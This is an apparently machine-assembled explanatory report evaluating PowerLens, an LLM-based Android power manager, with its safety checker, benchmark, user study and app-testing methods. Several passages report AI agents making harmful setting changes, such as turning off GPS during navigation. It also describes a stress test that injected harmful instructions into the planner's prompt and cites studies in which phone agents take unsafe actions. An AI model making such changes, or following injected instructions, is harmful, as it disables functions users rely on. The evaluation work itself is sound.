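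PowerLens controls 18 settings and was tested on seven categories of app, which makes 126 pairs of setting and category. For each pair, somebody has to decide whether the activity needs the setting. Even a complete table of these decisions would miss needs unrelated to the activity on the screen, such as the ticket gate, and changes that do harm only together, such as turning off both radios during a call.

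A developer could reverse the default, so that the planner may change a setting only if a rule lists the change as safe in that context. NFC would then stay on unless a rule allowed turning it off. An omission from the rules would cause a false block instead of a miss, which is preferable for alarm volume or Bluetooth. For refresh rate and dark mode, where a mistake usually does little harm, the ordinary default of allowing unlisted changes saves more power.

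### A brightness limit with no effect

The low-battery rule limits brightness to 512, which is 12.5% of the maximum on the test phone. Android's documented scale ends at 255, so on a phone that uses that scale, every brightness setting passes, even full brightness at 3% battery. An equivalent limit on that scale would be about 32.

A minimum fails in the opposite way. If a rule for reading maps in daylight required a brightness of at least 1600, no value on the shorter scale would satisfy it, so the checker would either reject every plan or raise the brightness to its maximum. Developers would probably notice this quickly, but a limit that never blocks anything gives no sign of a problem.

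Feng and colleagues ran their main experiments on a OnePlus phone, but the ten people in their user study had eight different phones made by Samsung, Xiaomi, Huawei and Honor. In the paper, the team does not say whether it converted the limit for those phones.

Writing the limit as a share of the phone's own range fixes this, and PowerLens already stores that range in its device profile. When a user installs the power manager, ordinary code can also test every possible value of a setting against each rule that limits it, which takes 255 comparisons per rule on a 255-step scale. If every value passes, the rule has no effect on that phone, and if every value fails, the rule cannot be satisfied.

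Percentages don't solve the whole problem, because 12.5% of a very bright screen gives more light than 12.5% of a dim one. The same stored value can also produce different amounts of light on a single phone when the screen's current maximum changes, because Cordon's *SCREEN_BRIGHTNESS - map 255 to current max*, a change to Android's code, ties the top of the scale to that maximum.

### When Android changes what a value means

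The navigation rule requires location mode 3, which used to mean high accuracy. According to Android Developers, Android has treated modes 1, 2 and 3 all as "on" since Android 9. The same page warns programmers not to rely on the value being present.

PowerLens supports Android 7.0 and later, and the effect of its rule depends on the Android version. On Android 8, the rule prevents the planner from choosing "saving" mode, which would leave a driver without GPS. The test phone runs Android 15, where the documentation implies that "saving" and "high" do the same thing. If so, blocking "saving" on that phone doesn't protect users, and choosing it wouldn't save power. The rule still prevents the worst change, which is turning location off.

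The rule also misses restrictions that Android stores elsewhere. Android Developers' *PowerManager* lists the ways battery saver can affect location, and software has to use a separate command to check for them. The last two columns below are inferences from those descriptions.

| Code | Effect while battery saver is on | Map open on the screen | Ride recorder, screen off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Works | Works |
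| 1 | GPS off when the screen is off | Works | Loses GPS |
| 2 | All positioning off when the screen is off | Works | Loses its position |
| 3 | Positions only for foreground apps | Works | Depends on whether Android counts it as a foreground app |
| 4 | Fewer position updates when the screen is off | Works | Records a rougher track |

Power-saving codes 3 and 4 keep location on by definition, so the location mode can remain at 3 while an app receives few positions or none. The two sets of codes are also easy to confuse, because 3 means high accuracy as a location mode but means that background apps get no positions as a power-saving code.

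Android's programmers have changed the effects of these codes too. In *Fix Battery Saver location bugs*, Adams found that no part of Android used the foreground-only option, so choosing it had the same effect as choosing no restriction. Adams then made it work as described. A phone maker that selected this option and tested a ride recorder before the fix would have seen no problem, but the recorder might have failed after the next update even though no setting had changed.

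Some limits apply even when battery saver is off. Android Developers describes geofencing, which lets an app react when the phone enters or leaves an area. Android's limits on background location slow the reaction from tens of seconds to about two minutes. A two-minute delay is fine for turning on the heating but may be too slow for a reminder to get off the bus.

A better navigation rule for current phones would require that location is on and that battery saver does not stop the navigation app from receiving positions. Software can look up both. The developer should record which Android versions the rule has passed tests on and repeat the tests after each system update.

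### An app that stopped its own uploads

*Characterizing and Finding System Setting-Related Defects in Android Apps* (Sun, Su and colleagues, 2023) describes a user whose automatic photo uploads in NextCloud, a file-sharing app, had stopped for no apparent reason. After a long discussion, the developers traced the problem to power saving mode, which the user liked to leave on all day. The user had already exempted NextCloud from battery restrictions, but the uploads still did not run.

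The cause was in the app's own code. Before uploading, NextCloud checked whether the phone was in power saving mode but not whether the user had exempted the app. The developers fixed the problem by adding the second check.

A rule for uploads might require a working connection and a battery exemption, but the user's phone could have met both conditions while NextCloud held back the files. The rule's writer would have needed to know how NextCloud responds to power saving mode to predict that.

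The developers disagreed about whether an exemption from battery optimization should let automatic uploads run in power save mode. In a discussion on GitHub, tobiasKaminsky proposed using Android's public command to check for the exemption. AndyScherzinger replied that the exemption is different from permission to work during power save mode, so automatic uploads should still wait. Another comment included a warning about harm to the battery. Both positions were reasonable, because the user wanted the photos uploaded and had also asked the phone to save power.

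In the forum thread *Nextcloud Android client does not work with battery optimization or battery saver*, a user of version 3.31.1 reports that uploads wait for power saving mode to end, even when the app is open and the upload was started by hand. *Nextcloud Android App not observing UnMonitored Apps setting in Battery saver* describes the same message about waiting for power saving mode to end, although the user had put the app on the list of apps that the phone should not put to sleep. That user sometimes took days to notice that photos had not uploaded, and could have lost them if the phone had been lost in the meantime.

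The settings PowerLens controls could cause a similar failure, although battery saver is not one of them. Many apps let people restrict uploads to Wi-Fi. If PowerLens turns Wi-Fi off and leaves mobile data on, those uploads stop, even though the phone is still online and passes a rule that requires a connection.

An app can also depend on a setting that seems unrelated to its job. Sun and colleagues describe an app called Clover that froze at startup because power saving mode had disabled animations and the app could not play its opening animation. A rule that protected Clover's network connection would not have prevented the freeze.

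### Adding a rule after each failure

A defender of rules can accept all these examples and reply that each is simple to fix. Anyone who reads "brightness ≤ 512" next to a scale that ends at 255 can see the mistake, which would be much harder to find inside a language model. Rules also take little work to write. Three of the checks in Touchstone take between 28 and 49 lines of code each, and Masood and Nofal point out that writing one does not require solving the task or listing every correct answer. Once a phone has a rule for NFC, its owner should not be stopped at a ticket gate again because power saving turned NFC off.

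This is a good argument when failures are obvious and mild. The commuter finds out at once, pays with a card and can report the problem. The argument is much weaker for a glucose monitor, where the first failure could cause serious harm. That is a good reason to leave the settings of such functions alone by default.

Waiting for failures also doesn't reveal old rules that have stopped working. The location rule still passes some plans and blocks others on Android 15, so its results don't show that mode 3 has lost its meaning. Developers have to deliberately look for such rules, with tests like the one for brightness.

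### What new rules cost

Each new rule can also block harmless changes. After the ticket gate failure, a developer might require NFC to stay on at all times, which would protect commuters but keep the radio on for people who never pay by phone. Touchstone only allows conditions that every correct answer meets, so breaking one is always a valid reason to reject an answer. Many phone rules don't meet this standard. The navigation rule, for example, also blocks changes when someone is reading restaurant reviews.

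Masood and Nofal recommend testing a check on a separate set of examples before putting it into use, to measure what share of the answers it accepts are wrong and how many correct answers it rejects. A power manager could do something similar with its logs. At 80 cycles a day each, ten people in a two-week trial would produce about 11,200 plans. Running a proposed rule on these plans would show how many it would have changed, and a person could review a sample to judge how many of those changes were needed. The PowerLens log records only approved plans, so for a fair test it would also need to keep the planner's original proposals.

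The energy saving lost to the rules is harder to estimate from published results. A version of PowerLens that used one prompt and no rules saved 48.4% of the battery power that stock Android used, while the full system saved 38.8%. The rules account for some unknown part of that gap, because the simpler version also lacked the memory of users' preferences and the separate planning step. A direct test would run the same plans with and without one rule and measure battery use. Montgomery's tests of battery saver suggested that protecting a function sometimes uses less than 1% more battery.

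If developers add a rule after every complaint and never remove any, the planner will have fewer and fewer settings left to change. Developers should therefore remove rules that a later version of Android has made unnecessary. Keeping the original complaint beside each rule would help, because a later developer could repeat the failure and see whether the rule still prevents it.

### Who should maintain the rules?

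PowerLens loads its rules from a file on the phone, so a correction could reach users without updating the whole program. Someone still has to write the correction, and the knowledge needed is spread among several people.

The maker knows the phone's brightness scale, which commands work, and what battery saver does to location, so it should maintain the device profile and test the rules before each system update. Google can make this easier by keeping some facts the same across brands. For example, the Android Open Source Project's *8.3. Power-Saving Modes* requires makers to report power save mode through Android's standard command, so one rule can read it on every compliant phone. It also strongly recommends letting users see which apps are exempt from some power-saving features.

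An app's developers know what the app needs and how it responds to each setting. Nobody else could be expected to know that NextCloud postpones uploads or that Clover needs its opening animation. Developers could supply a short list with the app, such as "uploads need Wi-Fi" or "alerts need Bluetooth". But they might list everything, since wrongly blocking a setting change does them no harm, while a failure brings complaints. A phone maker or app store could limit this by testing the claims and showing users how much battery each requirement uses.

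Only users know how much a function matters to them. One person wants photos uploaded immediately because the phone is their work camera, and another would rather have the battery last until midnight. Users can choose which functions must keep working, and the developer's list can map those functions to settings.

In the NextCloud case, the user had used the exemption to express a choice, but the developers disagreed about what it meant. A separate switch in the app for uploading during power saving would have been clearer. A user in the NextCloud forum points out that Syncthing, another file-syncing app, already has an option to start despite such restrictions. If apps shared this choice with the power manager, the manager could keep the upload connection on for people who want it and save power for everyone else.

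## What did the published tests of such a checker find?

Feng and colleagues tested PowerLens on a benchmark they built, PowerLensBench, and in daily use by ten people. On the benchmark, the checker cut the share of changes that broke a rule from 17.0% to 0.59%. That is a large drop, but it includes only violations of the checker's own rules, not any harm those rules don't cover.

### The benchmark

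PowerLensBench has 48 tasks in 25 apps, spread over seven categories. Navigation has eight tasks in four apps (Google Maps, Baidu Maps, Amap and NAVITIME), and meetings have seven tasks in Zoom, Webex, Microsoft Teams and Tencent Meeting. No category covers alarm clocks, phone calls or medical apps. Each task is set at three battery levels (above 60%, 30 to 60%, and below 30%), which makes 144 scenarios.

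To score plans against the settings users would want, the team invented five users: a power user who wants a bright screen at 120 Hz, a student who accepts most power saving, a commuter who navigates outdoors, a professional with regular work calls, and a traveller whose preferences change with place and connection. GPT-5.4 then wrote target values for all 18 settings. The test was fairer because GPT-5.4's prompt asked only what the user would prefer, with no power-saving goal, and because PowerLens never received the targets.

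The targets are coarse, though, because GPT-5.4 wrote only one set for each combination of user, app category and battery level, 105 in all. Following a route and searching for a restaurant therefore appear to share targets, although only following a route needs a precise position every second.

Feng and colleagues used invented users because they considered it impractical to ask real ones. They estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to choose settings for one scenario, or about 180 hours per user in total. But 144 scenarios at 15 minutes each take 36 hours, so 180 hours is the total for all five users. GPT-5.4 produced only 21 sets of targets per user, which would take a person just over five hours, so asking a few real people looks quite feasible.

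It would also have been safer, because one of the papers the team cites in support of invented users mostly warns against them. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) generated about a million artificial people and asked them survey questions. The more detail a language model had added to a person's description, the more the answers differed from those of the real population. In one simulation of the 2024 US presidential election, the Democratic candidate won every state. The artificial people also tended to prefer an expensive, environmentally friendly car to a cheaper one that was not. If they have a similar preference in phone settings, which is only a guess, invented users would tolerate more power saving than real ones.

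Models that play users in conversation have similar problems. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 such models with 451 people on customer service tasks. The models were too cooperative and too alike, and agents succeeded more often with them than with people. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer.

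Before the test, PowerLens also learned from its invented users during a simulated week in which they corrected its changes, and this raised its accuracy from 71.4% to 81.7%. Real people probably correct their phones less consistently, so they might see a smaller gain. But even 71.4% is higher than the 63.5% that fixed rules achieved, so the ranking would probably be the same with real users. The violation rate does not depend on the targets.

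### What the scores measure

Feng and colleagues report four scores:

- **Violation rate:** the share of setting changes that break a hard rule.
- **Action accuracy:** the weighted share of settings that match the user's target, exactly for settings with a few options and within 10% for numbers such as brightness.
- **Energy saving:** the reduction in battery use compared with standard Android, in the same app and over a session of the same length.
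- **Experience score:** a number that starts at 5 and falls for each setting that misses its target.

The experience score sounds like a rating from a user, but it comes from a formula. No person gave it.

Two of these scores are poor at detecting a disabled function because of how they weight settings. Accuracy gives the most weight to settings on which the five users differ. All five presumably want high-accuracy location while they navigate. If so, location has little or no weight in that situation, and a plan that turned it off would barely lower the score. The experience score gives more weight to settings that people often change by hand, such as brightness and media volume. Few people change the location mode or Bluetooth as often, so mistakes with those settings should lower the score less.

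Removing the checker raised violations to 17.0% and lowered the experience score from 4.3 to 3.72, but it reduced accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points.

The violation rate has a different weakness. It is a share of changes, so harmless changes lower it. A plan that turns off GPS during a drive and makes one harmless change has a violation rate of 50%. With nine harmless changes, the rate is 10%, but the driver still loses the map. The share of plans with at least one violation, or the number of violations per day, would be more useful to someone deciding whether to install the system.

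The team estimated energy use with Battery Historian, a Google tool that analyses a phone's logs. Android Developers' *Analyze power use with Battery Historian* describes the tool's figure for each app as an estimate, so the savings are less certain than power meter readings would be. Errors in the estimates probably affected every method similarly, which makes the comparison between methods more reliable than the exact percentages.

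### PowerLens against three alternatives

The main comparison has 240 runs, one for each pair of task and invented user. The fixed rules choose settings by app category, without a language model. The single-prompt version uses the same model as PowerLens but does everything in one call, with no memory and no check.

| Method | Violation rate | Energy saving | Accuracy | Experience score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
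| Battery Saver | 0.8% | 4.6% | 48.3% | 3.6 |
| Fixed rules | 1.2% | 19.9% | 63.5% | 3.4 |
| Single prompt | 12.5% | 48.4% | 52.1% | 2.5 |
| PowerLens | 0.6% | 38.8% | 81.7% | 4.3 |

The single prompt saved the most energy, but it did so by turning off GPS and setting the screen to minimum brightness. One in eight of its changes broke a hard rule. PowerLens kept most of that saving with about a twentieth of the violation rate, which is the most convincing result in the table.

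The difference between PowerLens and Battery Saver is much less certain, because the team does not report how many changes each rate is based on. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), an analysis of how AI developers report safety tests, points out that readers cannot assess a rate without its denominator. If each of the 240 runs made two changes, 0.6% would be about three violations and 0.8% about four. If the team counted all 18 settings in every run, the totals would be about 26 and 35. Chance could easily explain either gap, but not the gap between PowerLens and the single prompt, which would have about 60 violations even on the smaller count.

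Battery Saver's low rate is also weak evidence that it is safe. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight phone agents at 700 risky moments, such as a payment request. One agent, AutoGLM 9B, took the unsafe action in only 9.5% of cases, but it took the safe action in only 19.0% and did nothing useful in the rest. Battery Saver saved only 4.6% of the energy, so it may have broken few rules because it changed few of the settings they cover.

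Battery Saver can also cause harm that the violation rate does not count. In a demonstration video by Feng and colleagues, two phones start a download and then lock their screens. The download stops on the phone using Battery Saver but finishes on the one using PowerLens. Stopping a download breaks neither of the two published hard rules.

PowerLens saved 38.8% on average, but the saving varied widely by activity. For reading, it saved 48.1% to 60.4%, depending on the battery level. For navigation it saved 23.6% to 30.8%, and for meetings 18.7% to 26.5%. Someone who mainly uses a phone for driving directions and video calls should expect to save much less than the average.

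### With and without the check

When PowerLens ran without the checker, an average of 17.0% of its changes broke a rule. The rate was highest for meetings (28.6%) and navigation (23.4%), out of seven categories. Both activities depend on parts of the phone that use a lot of power, so turning those parts off would save battery. With the checker, the average fell to 0.59%, a reduction of 96.5%.

PowerLens without its checker broke more rules than the single prompt (17.0% against 12.5%), although it is much better at choosing the settings users want. Feng and colleagues suggest that the single prompt is less capable and therefore less systematic in its unsafe choices. Tang and colleagues also found that an agent's ability does not always predict its safety. Two of their agents, Claude Opus 4.6 and MobileAgent 3.5, scored almost the same on ordinary phone tasks (53.0% and 52.8%), but the first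 took the unsafe action at 7.9% of the risky moments and the second at 34.8%. Replacing the planner with a stronger model therefore may not reduce the need for the checker.

The team does not say whether the planner still had the rules in its prompt during the unchecked runs. If the rules were there, the 17.0% shows how often a model breaks rules it has been given. If they were not, some of the 96.5% reduction may be due to the prompt rather than the checker.

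In a stress test, the researchers added instructions to the planner's prompt that pushed it towards harmful plans:

| Protection | Violation rate |
|---|---|
| No check | 24.5% |
| Hard rules only | 7.9% |
| Hard and contextual rules | 1.6% |

The checker still removed more than nine in ten violations, so it does not depend on the planner following the rules. The middle row is puzzling, because if a violation is a change that breaks a hard rule, an exact check of the hard rules should leave none. Either the model applied those rules incorrectly, or the team also counted broken contextual rules in this test. The second explanation would account for the further drop to 1.6%, but the count would then not follow the paper's own definition.

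### Who decides what counts as a violation?

A low violation rate is evidence that the checker follows its rules, but it doesn't show whether the rules cover what users need. If the developers of PowerLens deleted the navigation rule, the planner could turn off GPS during a drive, and the measured rate would stay the same or fall because the change would no longer break any rule. Adding a good new rule could raise the rate, since the checker might sometimes fail to apply it.

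The team attributes the remaining 0.59% to combinations of settings that no rule covers, which cannot be violations by its own definition. There are at least three other possibilities, and each calls for a different repair:

- The team used a broader standard than the published definition, in which case PowerLens needs more rules.
- The model misapplied a rule, in which case ordinary code should do the checking.
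- The commands differed from the approved plan, in which case the phone should compare its settings with the plan afterwards.

A list of the remaining violations would settle the question, and it would probably be short.

Code can bring this kind of violation down to zero. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) reports tests in which agents without coded checks broke enforceable rules in 20 to 78% of their runs. It describes such violations as prevented "by construction" once code enforced the rules, with no loss in task performance. But even if PowerLens reached 0% in the same way, it could still leave NFC off when a user needs it to catch a train.

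A checker can pass a test its developers chose and still miss other faults. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested programs that decide whether an AI agent has finished its work properly, by deliberately damaging finished work and counting how often the programs accepted it. Once repaired with the help of this test, the programs accepted none of 209 damaged pieces. When the work was then damaged in new ways, the unchanged programs accepted 23.3% of it. That figure applies only to these programs, but the increase from zero shows that the first result was a poor guide to how they would handle unfamiliar faults. PowerLens has had only the equivalent of the first test.

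Results also look worse when someone other than the checker's designer sets the standard. *OSGuard* (2026) tests agents that operate computers, and its tasks include conditions that the agent must preserve. Without a guard, 37.8% of the runs ended with the task done but a condition broken. The best guard correctly judged 79.9% of individual actions in a separate test, but it reduced the unsafe runs only modestly. A rule-based checker could do better, because the guards had to recognise each hazard themselves, which is harder than applying a written rule. But phone users also set conditions that the rule writer has never seen.

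In a fairer test of PowerLens, people who had not read the rules would list what each task needs. The team could then count every plan that took away something on those lists.

### How many violations is that in a day?

A rate of 0.59% sounds negligible, but PowerLens acts often. As an illustration, take the 80 cycles a day that the team assumes, and suppose that each plan makes two changes, like the Instagram plan described earlier:

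80 × 2 × 0.0059 ≈ 0.9 violations a day

That is between six and seven a week. Without the checker, the same calculation gives about 27 a day. The result depends heavily on the number of changes per plan. With five, it would be 2.4 a day. The calculation also assumes that a normal day resembles the benchmark.

Many of these violations, such as leaving the map bright for a driver at 8% battery, would not disable anything. Others might last only a few minutes, until the next cycle corrects them. But the total leaves out any harmful change that no rule forbids.

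### What would a perfect score prove?

Suppose PowerLens had made no harmful change in any of the 240 runs. Its true failure rate could still be well above zero, because a rare failure may not appear in a small test. If each run has a probability p of failing, and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result. For small p, the answer is close to

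p = 3 / n

Under the statistical rule of three, 240 runs without a failure give an upper limit of 3 / 240, or 1.25%, on the failure rate at 95% confidence. At 80 plans a day, a 1.25% failure rate means an average of one harmful plan a day, so even a perfect score on this benchmark would not have ruled out daily failures.

Medical researchers use the same rule when no patient in a trial has a side effect. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to safety tests of AI models and gives the number of trials without a failure needed to rule out a given failure rate. The last column below shows what each rate means for a phone that makes 80 plans a day.

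| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | What that rate would mean for one user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | A harmful plan almost every day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | One about every 12 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | One about every four months |

Ruling out the first failure rate might be enough for a dim screen, but even one failure every four months is too many for a glucose alert.

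The 240 runs also provide less evidence than 240 independent runs would. Each task appears five times, once for each invented user, and an app screen that causes an error for the commuter will probably cause one for the student too. Kaur gives a standard correction that divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials in a group and ρ measures how similar their results are, from 0 to 1. With groups of five and an assumed ρ of 0.5, the 240 runs are equivalent to about 80 independent runs, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of roughly 3.75% on the failure rate. Navigation has only 40 runs, so even if all were independent and none failed, the failure rate could still be as high as 7.5% by the same rule.

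A clean result applies only to situations like those in the test, as Kaur notes, so more runs of the same kind would still leave other situations untested. For example, a thousand runs with one map app open would not show what happens when a driver switches to Spotify.

### Ten people for two weeks

The user study came closer to real life. Ten people aged 20 to 58 used PowerLens on their phones for 14 days and then answered a short questionnaire:

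- Five rarely or never noticed its changes.
- Eight reported no significant interference with daily use.
- Eight thought their battery lasted longer, though only three of them called the improvement significant.
- Nine were willing to keep using it.

The average satisfaction was 4.2 out of 5, a good result for a research prototype that changes settings without asking. But with only ten people, the results are imprecise. If two of the ten experienced significant interference, the share among all users could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

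Even on the last day, participants reversed 4.9% of the changes, about eight times the benchmark's violation rate. Most reversals were probably matters of taste, such as how dim a screen should be. Still, participants objected to many changes that broke no hard rule.

The study's published results do not include a violation rate or a measured energy saving, and they do not show whether anyone missed a call, an alarm or a turn. The study had no comparison period with PowerLens switched off, so the reports of longer battery life may partly reflect what people expected. The team does not mention any participant who relied on a medical device.

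When a drug trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, and how many patients they studied and for how long. The PowerLens study does fairly well on sample size and duration. If all of its roughly 11,200 plans had been independent and confirmed harmless, the rule of three would have put the failure rate below about 0.03%, or one harmful plan per user every 47 days. But the study could detect harm only when a participant reversed a change or remembered a problem two weeks later.

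## How can a test find a broken function that no rule names?

A violation rate like the one on PowerLensBench measures only broken rules, so it misses any harm the rules don't cover. To find that harm, a test has to run real apps under a plan and detect when one stops working properly. Software testers call the method for judging this a test oracle. Checking for crashes is an easy oracle to use because Android reports them. But if a navigation app's voice prompts stop during a drive, the phone reports no error, and a test that checks only for crashes will pass.

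### How apps fail when a setting changes

Sun and colleagues, who described the NextCloud uploads that stopped in power saving mode, collected 1,074 defects from the bug reports of 180 Android apps. In each case, an app failed to handle a change to a system setting, such as the network, location or screen rotation. These are defects in the apps, not errors by a language model, but a power manager changes many of the same settings, so even a sensible plan can trigger them.

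The defects affected 162 of the apps (90%). Most of them, 759 or about 70.7%, did not cause a crash:

| What happened | Defects |
|---|---|
| The app crashed | 315 |
| The app ignored the new setting | 285 |
| The screen displayed wrongly | 218 |
| A function stopped working | 197 |
| Something else | 59 |

When a function stopped working, the app usually gave no warning. One user of Signal, a messaging app, stopped receiving notifications after switching from Wi-Fi to mobile data. A rule that required "Wi-Fi or mobile data" would have allowed that switch. Some failures outlast the setting that caused them. When a WordPress user turned on airplane mode while publishing a post, the upload got stuck and stayed stuck after the connection came back.

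### Comparing two runs

Metamorphic testing can find such failures even when the tester doesn't know the correct result in advance. The tester checks whether an expected relation holds between two runs of the same program. For example, a tester may not know the shortest route between two towns, but adding a compulsory stop should never make it shorter, so a program that then returns a shorter route has a fault.

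Sun and colleagues built a testing tool, SetDroid, around a relation for settings: if a setting changes and then changes back, the app should behave as if nothing had happened. The test works as follows:

1. Open the same app on two identical phones, A and B, with the same settings.
2. Pick a random button or other element on A's screen and perform the same action on both phones.
3. At a random point, change one setting on B.
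4. Restore the setting, either immediately or when the app asks for it.
5. Continue with the same actions on both phones. If the next action needs a button that appears on A but not on B, report a likely defect.
6. Replay the reported sequence several times, and discard the report if the failure does not recur.

In step 4, SetDroid waits for the app to request the setting, which tests whether the app warns the user. A map app, for example, should show a warning when location is off. If it does, SetDroid turns location back on and continues. Otherwise, location stays off, and the two screens may start to differ.

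SetDroid has four pairs of changes for location and power saving:

| Change on phone B | How SetDroid restores it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Turn location off | Turn location on | When the app asks |
| Set location to "device only" | Set location to "high accuracy" | When the app asks |
| Turn power saving mode on | Exempt the app from power saving | Immediately |
| Turn power saving mode on | Turn power saving mode off | When the app asks |

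SetDroid found 42 previously unknown defects in 26 open-source apps and 17 more in five commercial apps, including WeChat and TikTok. Of these 59 defects, 49 did not cause a crash. ByteDance, which makes TikTok, then tested the app with SetDroid for two months and found another 53 defects.

Changing the settings while the app was running made a large difference. When the team changed them only before starting each open-source app, and looked only for crashes, they found three defects. Of the defects in their bug reports that they analysed for timing, about 43% appeared when a setting changed during use. A power manager changes settings during use all day, so a test that changes them only before the app starts would miss many of the failures a power manager can cause.

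About 17% of SetDroid's reports under this relation were false alarms, mostly because an app could legitimately look different after the change. A separate relation, for settings such as language, requires the screen to change. At first, 80.8% of its reports were wrong, largely because the tool flagged news articles from the web that did not switch language along with the app's menus. Ignoring text that did not come from the app itself cut this to 19.4%. A power-saving plan is supposed to change some things, so a test for it will also produce false alarms unless it specifies which differences are acceptable.

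### What a comparison of screens misses

SetDroid compares the buttons, text and other elements on the two screens. This works poorly for navigation. In OpenBikeSharing, an app for finding shared bicycles, a missing permission kept the user's position off the map. SetDroid did not detect this because the screen contained the same elements with or without the position. It also found no defects involving sound. A phone that showed a driver the wrong street and gave no voice prompts could therefore pass the test.

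Sun and colleagues also wrote SetChecker, which searches code for places where an app uses a function without checking the relevant setting. It found the OpenBikeSharing defect and did better than SetDroid on location and sound. But it needs readable code, which a power manager's developer will not have for most commercial apps.

Restoring the setting before comparing the screens can hide a defect too. In *Spotting Setting-Related UI Display Bugs in Android Apps*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimate that SetDroid's relation works for only 36 of the 218 display defects (16.5%) in Sun and colleagues' collection. The others usually appear while the setting is changed and disappear when it changes back. For example, dark mode made a Signal warning unreadable by turning its text white but leaving its pale background unchanged. PowerLens can leave dark mode on for hours, so a test should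 compare the phones during the plan as well as afterwards.

Huang and colleagues' tool, SUDFinder, looks for interface elements that stop matching each other after a setting change. If two pieces of text have the same colours before the change, their colours should still match afterwards. The tool makes similar comparisons for alignment, distance and overlap. In 29 apps it reported 129 defects, of which 98 were real, and developers have confirmed 67. SetDroid found none of those 98, but it found ten others, five of which were crashes.

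The team also asked three language models to find display defects in single screenshots. Only 9 to 21% of their reports were correct, depending on the model. One model reported that dark mode had left part of the screen blank, but the area was blank because the user had no events or tasks to show. The models were fairly old, and newer ones probably recognise more defects. Still, one screenshot cannot show whether the area was blank before the change, so any model also needs a screenshot taken before it.

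### Replaying a drive

The same idea can test a power-saving plan if the comparison covers what the driver sees and hears. The test below illustrates this with invented results.

A developer records a 20-minute drive with 12 turns. The car leaves the range of the home Wi-Fi after one minute, and the driver later takes a wrong turn, so the app has to find a new route. Two identical phones then replay the drive in the same navigation app, with no stored maps. Once guidance has started, one phone receives this plan:

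- Lower the refresh rate from 120 to 60.
- Turn mobile data off.
- Lower the media volume from 110 to 10, out of 160.

The plan breaks neither of PowerLens's two published hard rules, because location stays at high accuracy and the battery is at 45%.

The test needs to measure results outside the app where possible. Software that fed the recorded positions straight to the app would keep doing so even if the plan had turned off the GPS receiver. Instead, laboratory equipment can replay the satellite signals, or someone can drive the route with both phones in the car. A microphone should record the voice prompts, since an app may log a prompt as played even when nobody could hear it. A screenshot looks the same at any screen brightness, so checking whether the map is readable requires a camera or a light meter.

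| Measure | Usual settings | Usual settings, repeated | With the plan | After restoring the settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical position error | 4 m | 5 m | 5 m | 4 m |
| Turns with correct directions in time | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Voice prompts loud enough to hear | 24 of 24 | 23 of 24 | 0 of 16 | 24 of 24 |
| Time to find a new route | 3 s | 4 s | Never | 3 s |

Repeating the run without any plan shows how much the results normally vary. They may differ by one quiet prompt or an extra metre of error, but not by a missing route. With the plan, the phone can still determine its location, but after the wrong turn it can't find a new route because it has no connection. The driver therefore gets no directions for the last four turns, and the earlier prompts are too quiet to hear.

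To fill in the last column, the developer restores the settings without restarting the app and replays the drive again, and everything recovers. If the app had stayed stuck, as WordPress did, undoing the plan would not have been enough to fix it.

The developer can then replay the drive with one change at a time. Turning off mobile data causes the missing route, lowering the volume causes the silence, and lowering the refresh rate causes no problem. The checker now needs two new rules, one for mobile data and one for volume.

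The test reduces how much the developer has to foresee, although somebody still had to decide to measure the voice prompts. Prompts can fail because the volume is low, Bluetooth is off, the processor is too slow or Android has stopped the app in the background. A rule writer has to think of each cause, whereas one microphone detects the failure in every case, even when nobody has thought of the cause. But the replay does not test functions that the drive never uses. A plan that turned off NFC would pass, because the driver makes no contactless payments during the drive.

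### Choosing which combinations to test

A language model may propose new plans, so the developer needs to test other combinations of settings as well as past plans. The 18 settings of PowerLens have more than 10<sup>17</sup> combinations, and even a much smaller set takes too long to test. Marinho, Ferreira and colleagues, in *Evaluating testing strategies for resource related failures in mobile applications*, considered 14 phone features, such as Wi-Fi, location and battery saver, that can each be on or off. Testing a single app with all 16,384 (2<sup>14</sup>) combinations would have taken about 54 days.

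Pairwise testing requires only that every pair of values appear together in at least one test. For three radios, four tests are enough instead of eight:

| Test | Wi-Fi | Mobile data | Bluetooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On | On | Off |
| 2 | On | Off | On |
| 3 | Off | On | On |
| 4 | Off | Off | Off |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of on and off. Test 4 would therefore show that a video call ends when Wi-Fi and mobile data are both off, even if nobody had predicted that failure.

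The time saved by testing pairs of settings instead of every combination grows quickly with the number of settings. Suppose each of the 18 settings has two values, its usual one and a power-saving one. There are then 2<sup>18</sup>, or 262,144, combinations, and replaying a 20-minute drive for each would take about ten years. Eight drives are enough to cover every pair of values for any two settings.

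To see why, give each setting its own group of four drives in which it takes its power-saving value. Include drive 1 in every group, and never use the same group twice. For any two settings:

- Both take their power-saving values in drive 1.
- Their groups are the same size but not identical, so each setting saves power in at least one drive where the other keeps its usual value.
- The groups share drive 1, so together they contain at most seven drives. In at least one of the eight, both settings keep their usual values.

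There are 35 ways to choose the other three drives from the remaining seven, so eight drives would be enough for up to 35 settings.

Settings with more values need more tests, but the number stays manageable. According to *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (2019), ten settings with three values each have 59,049 combinations, but 14 tests are enough to cover every pair of values from any two settings. Seven settings with four values each need 21 tests. NIST, the US standards institute, notes that the smallest possible number of tests is generally unknown once settings have more than two values. However, a developer does not need the minimum, and a few extra tests do no harm.

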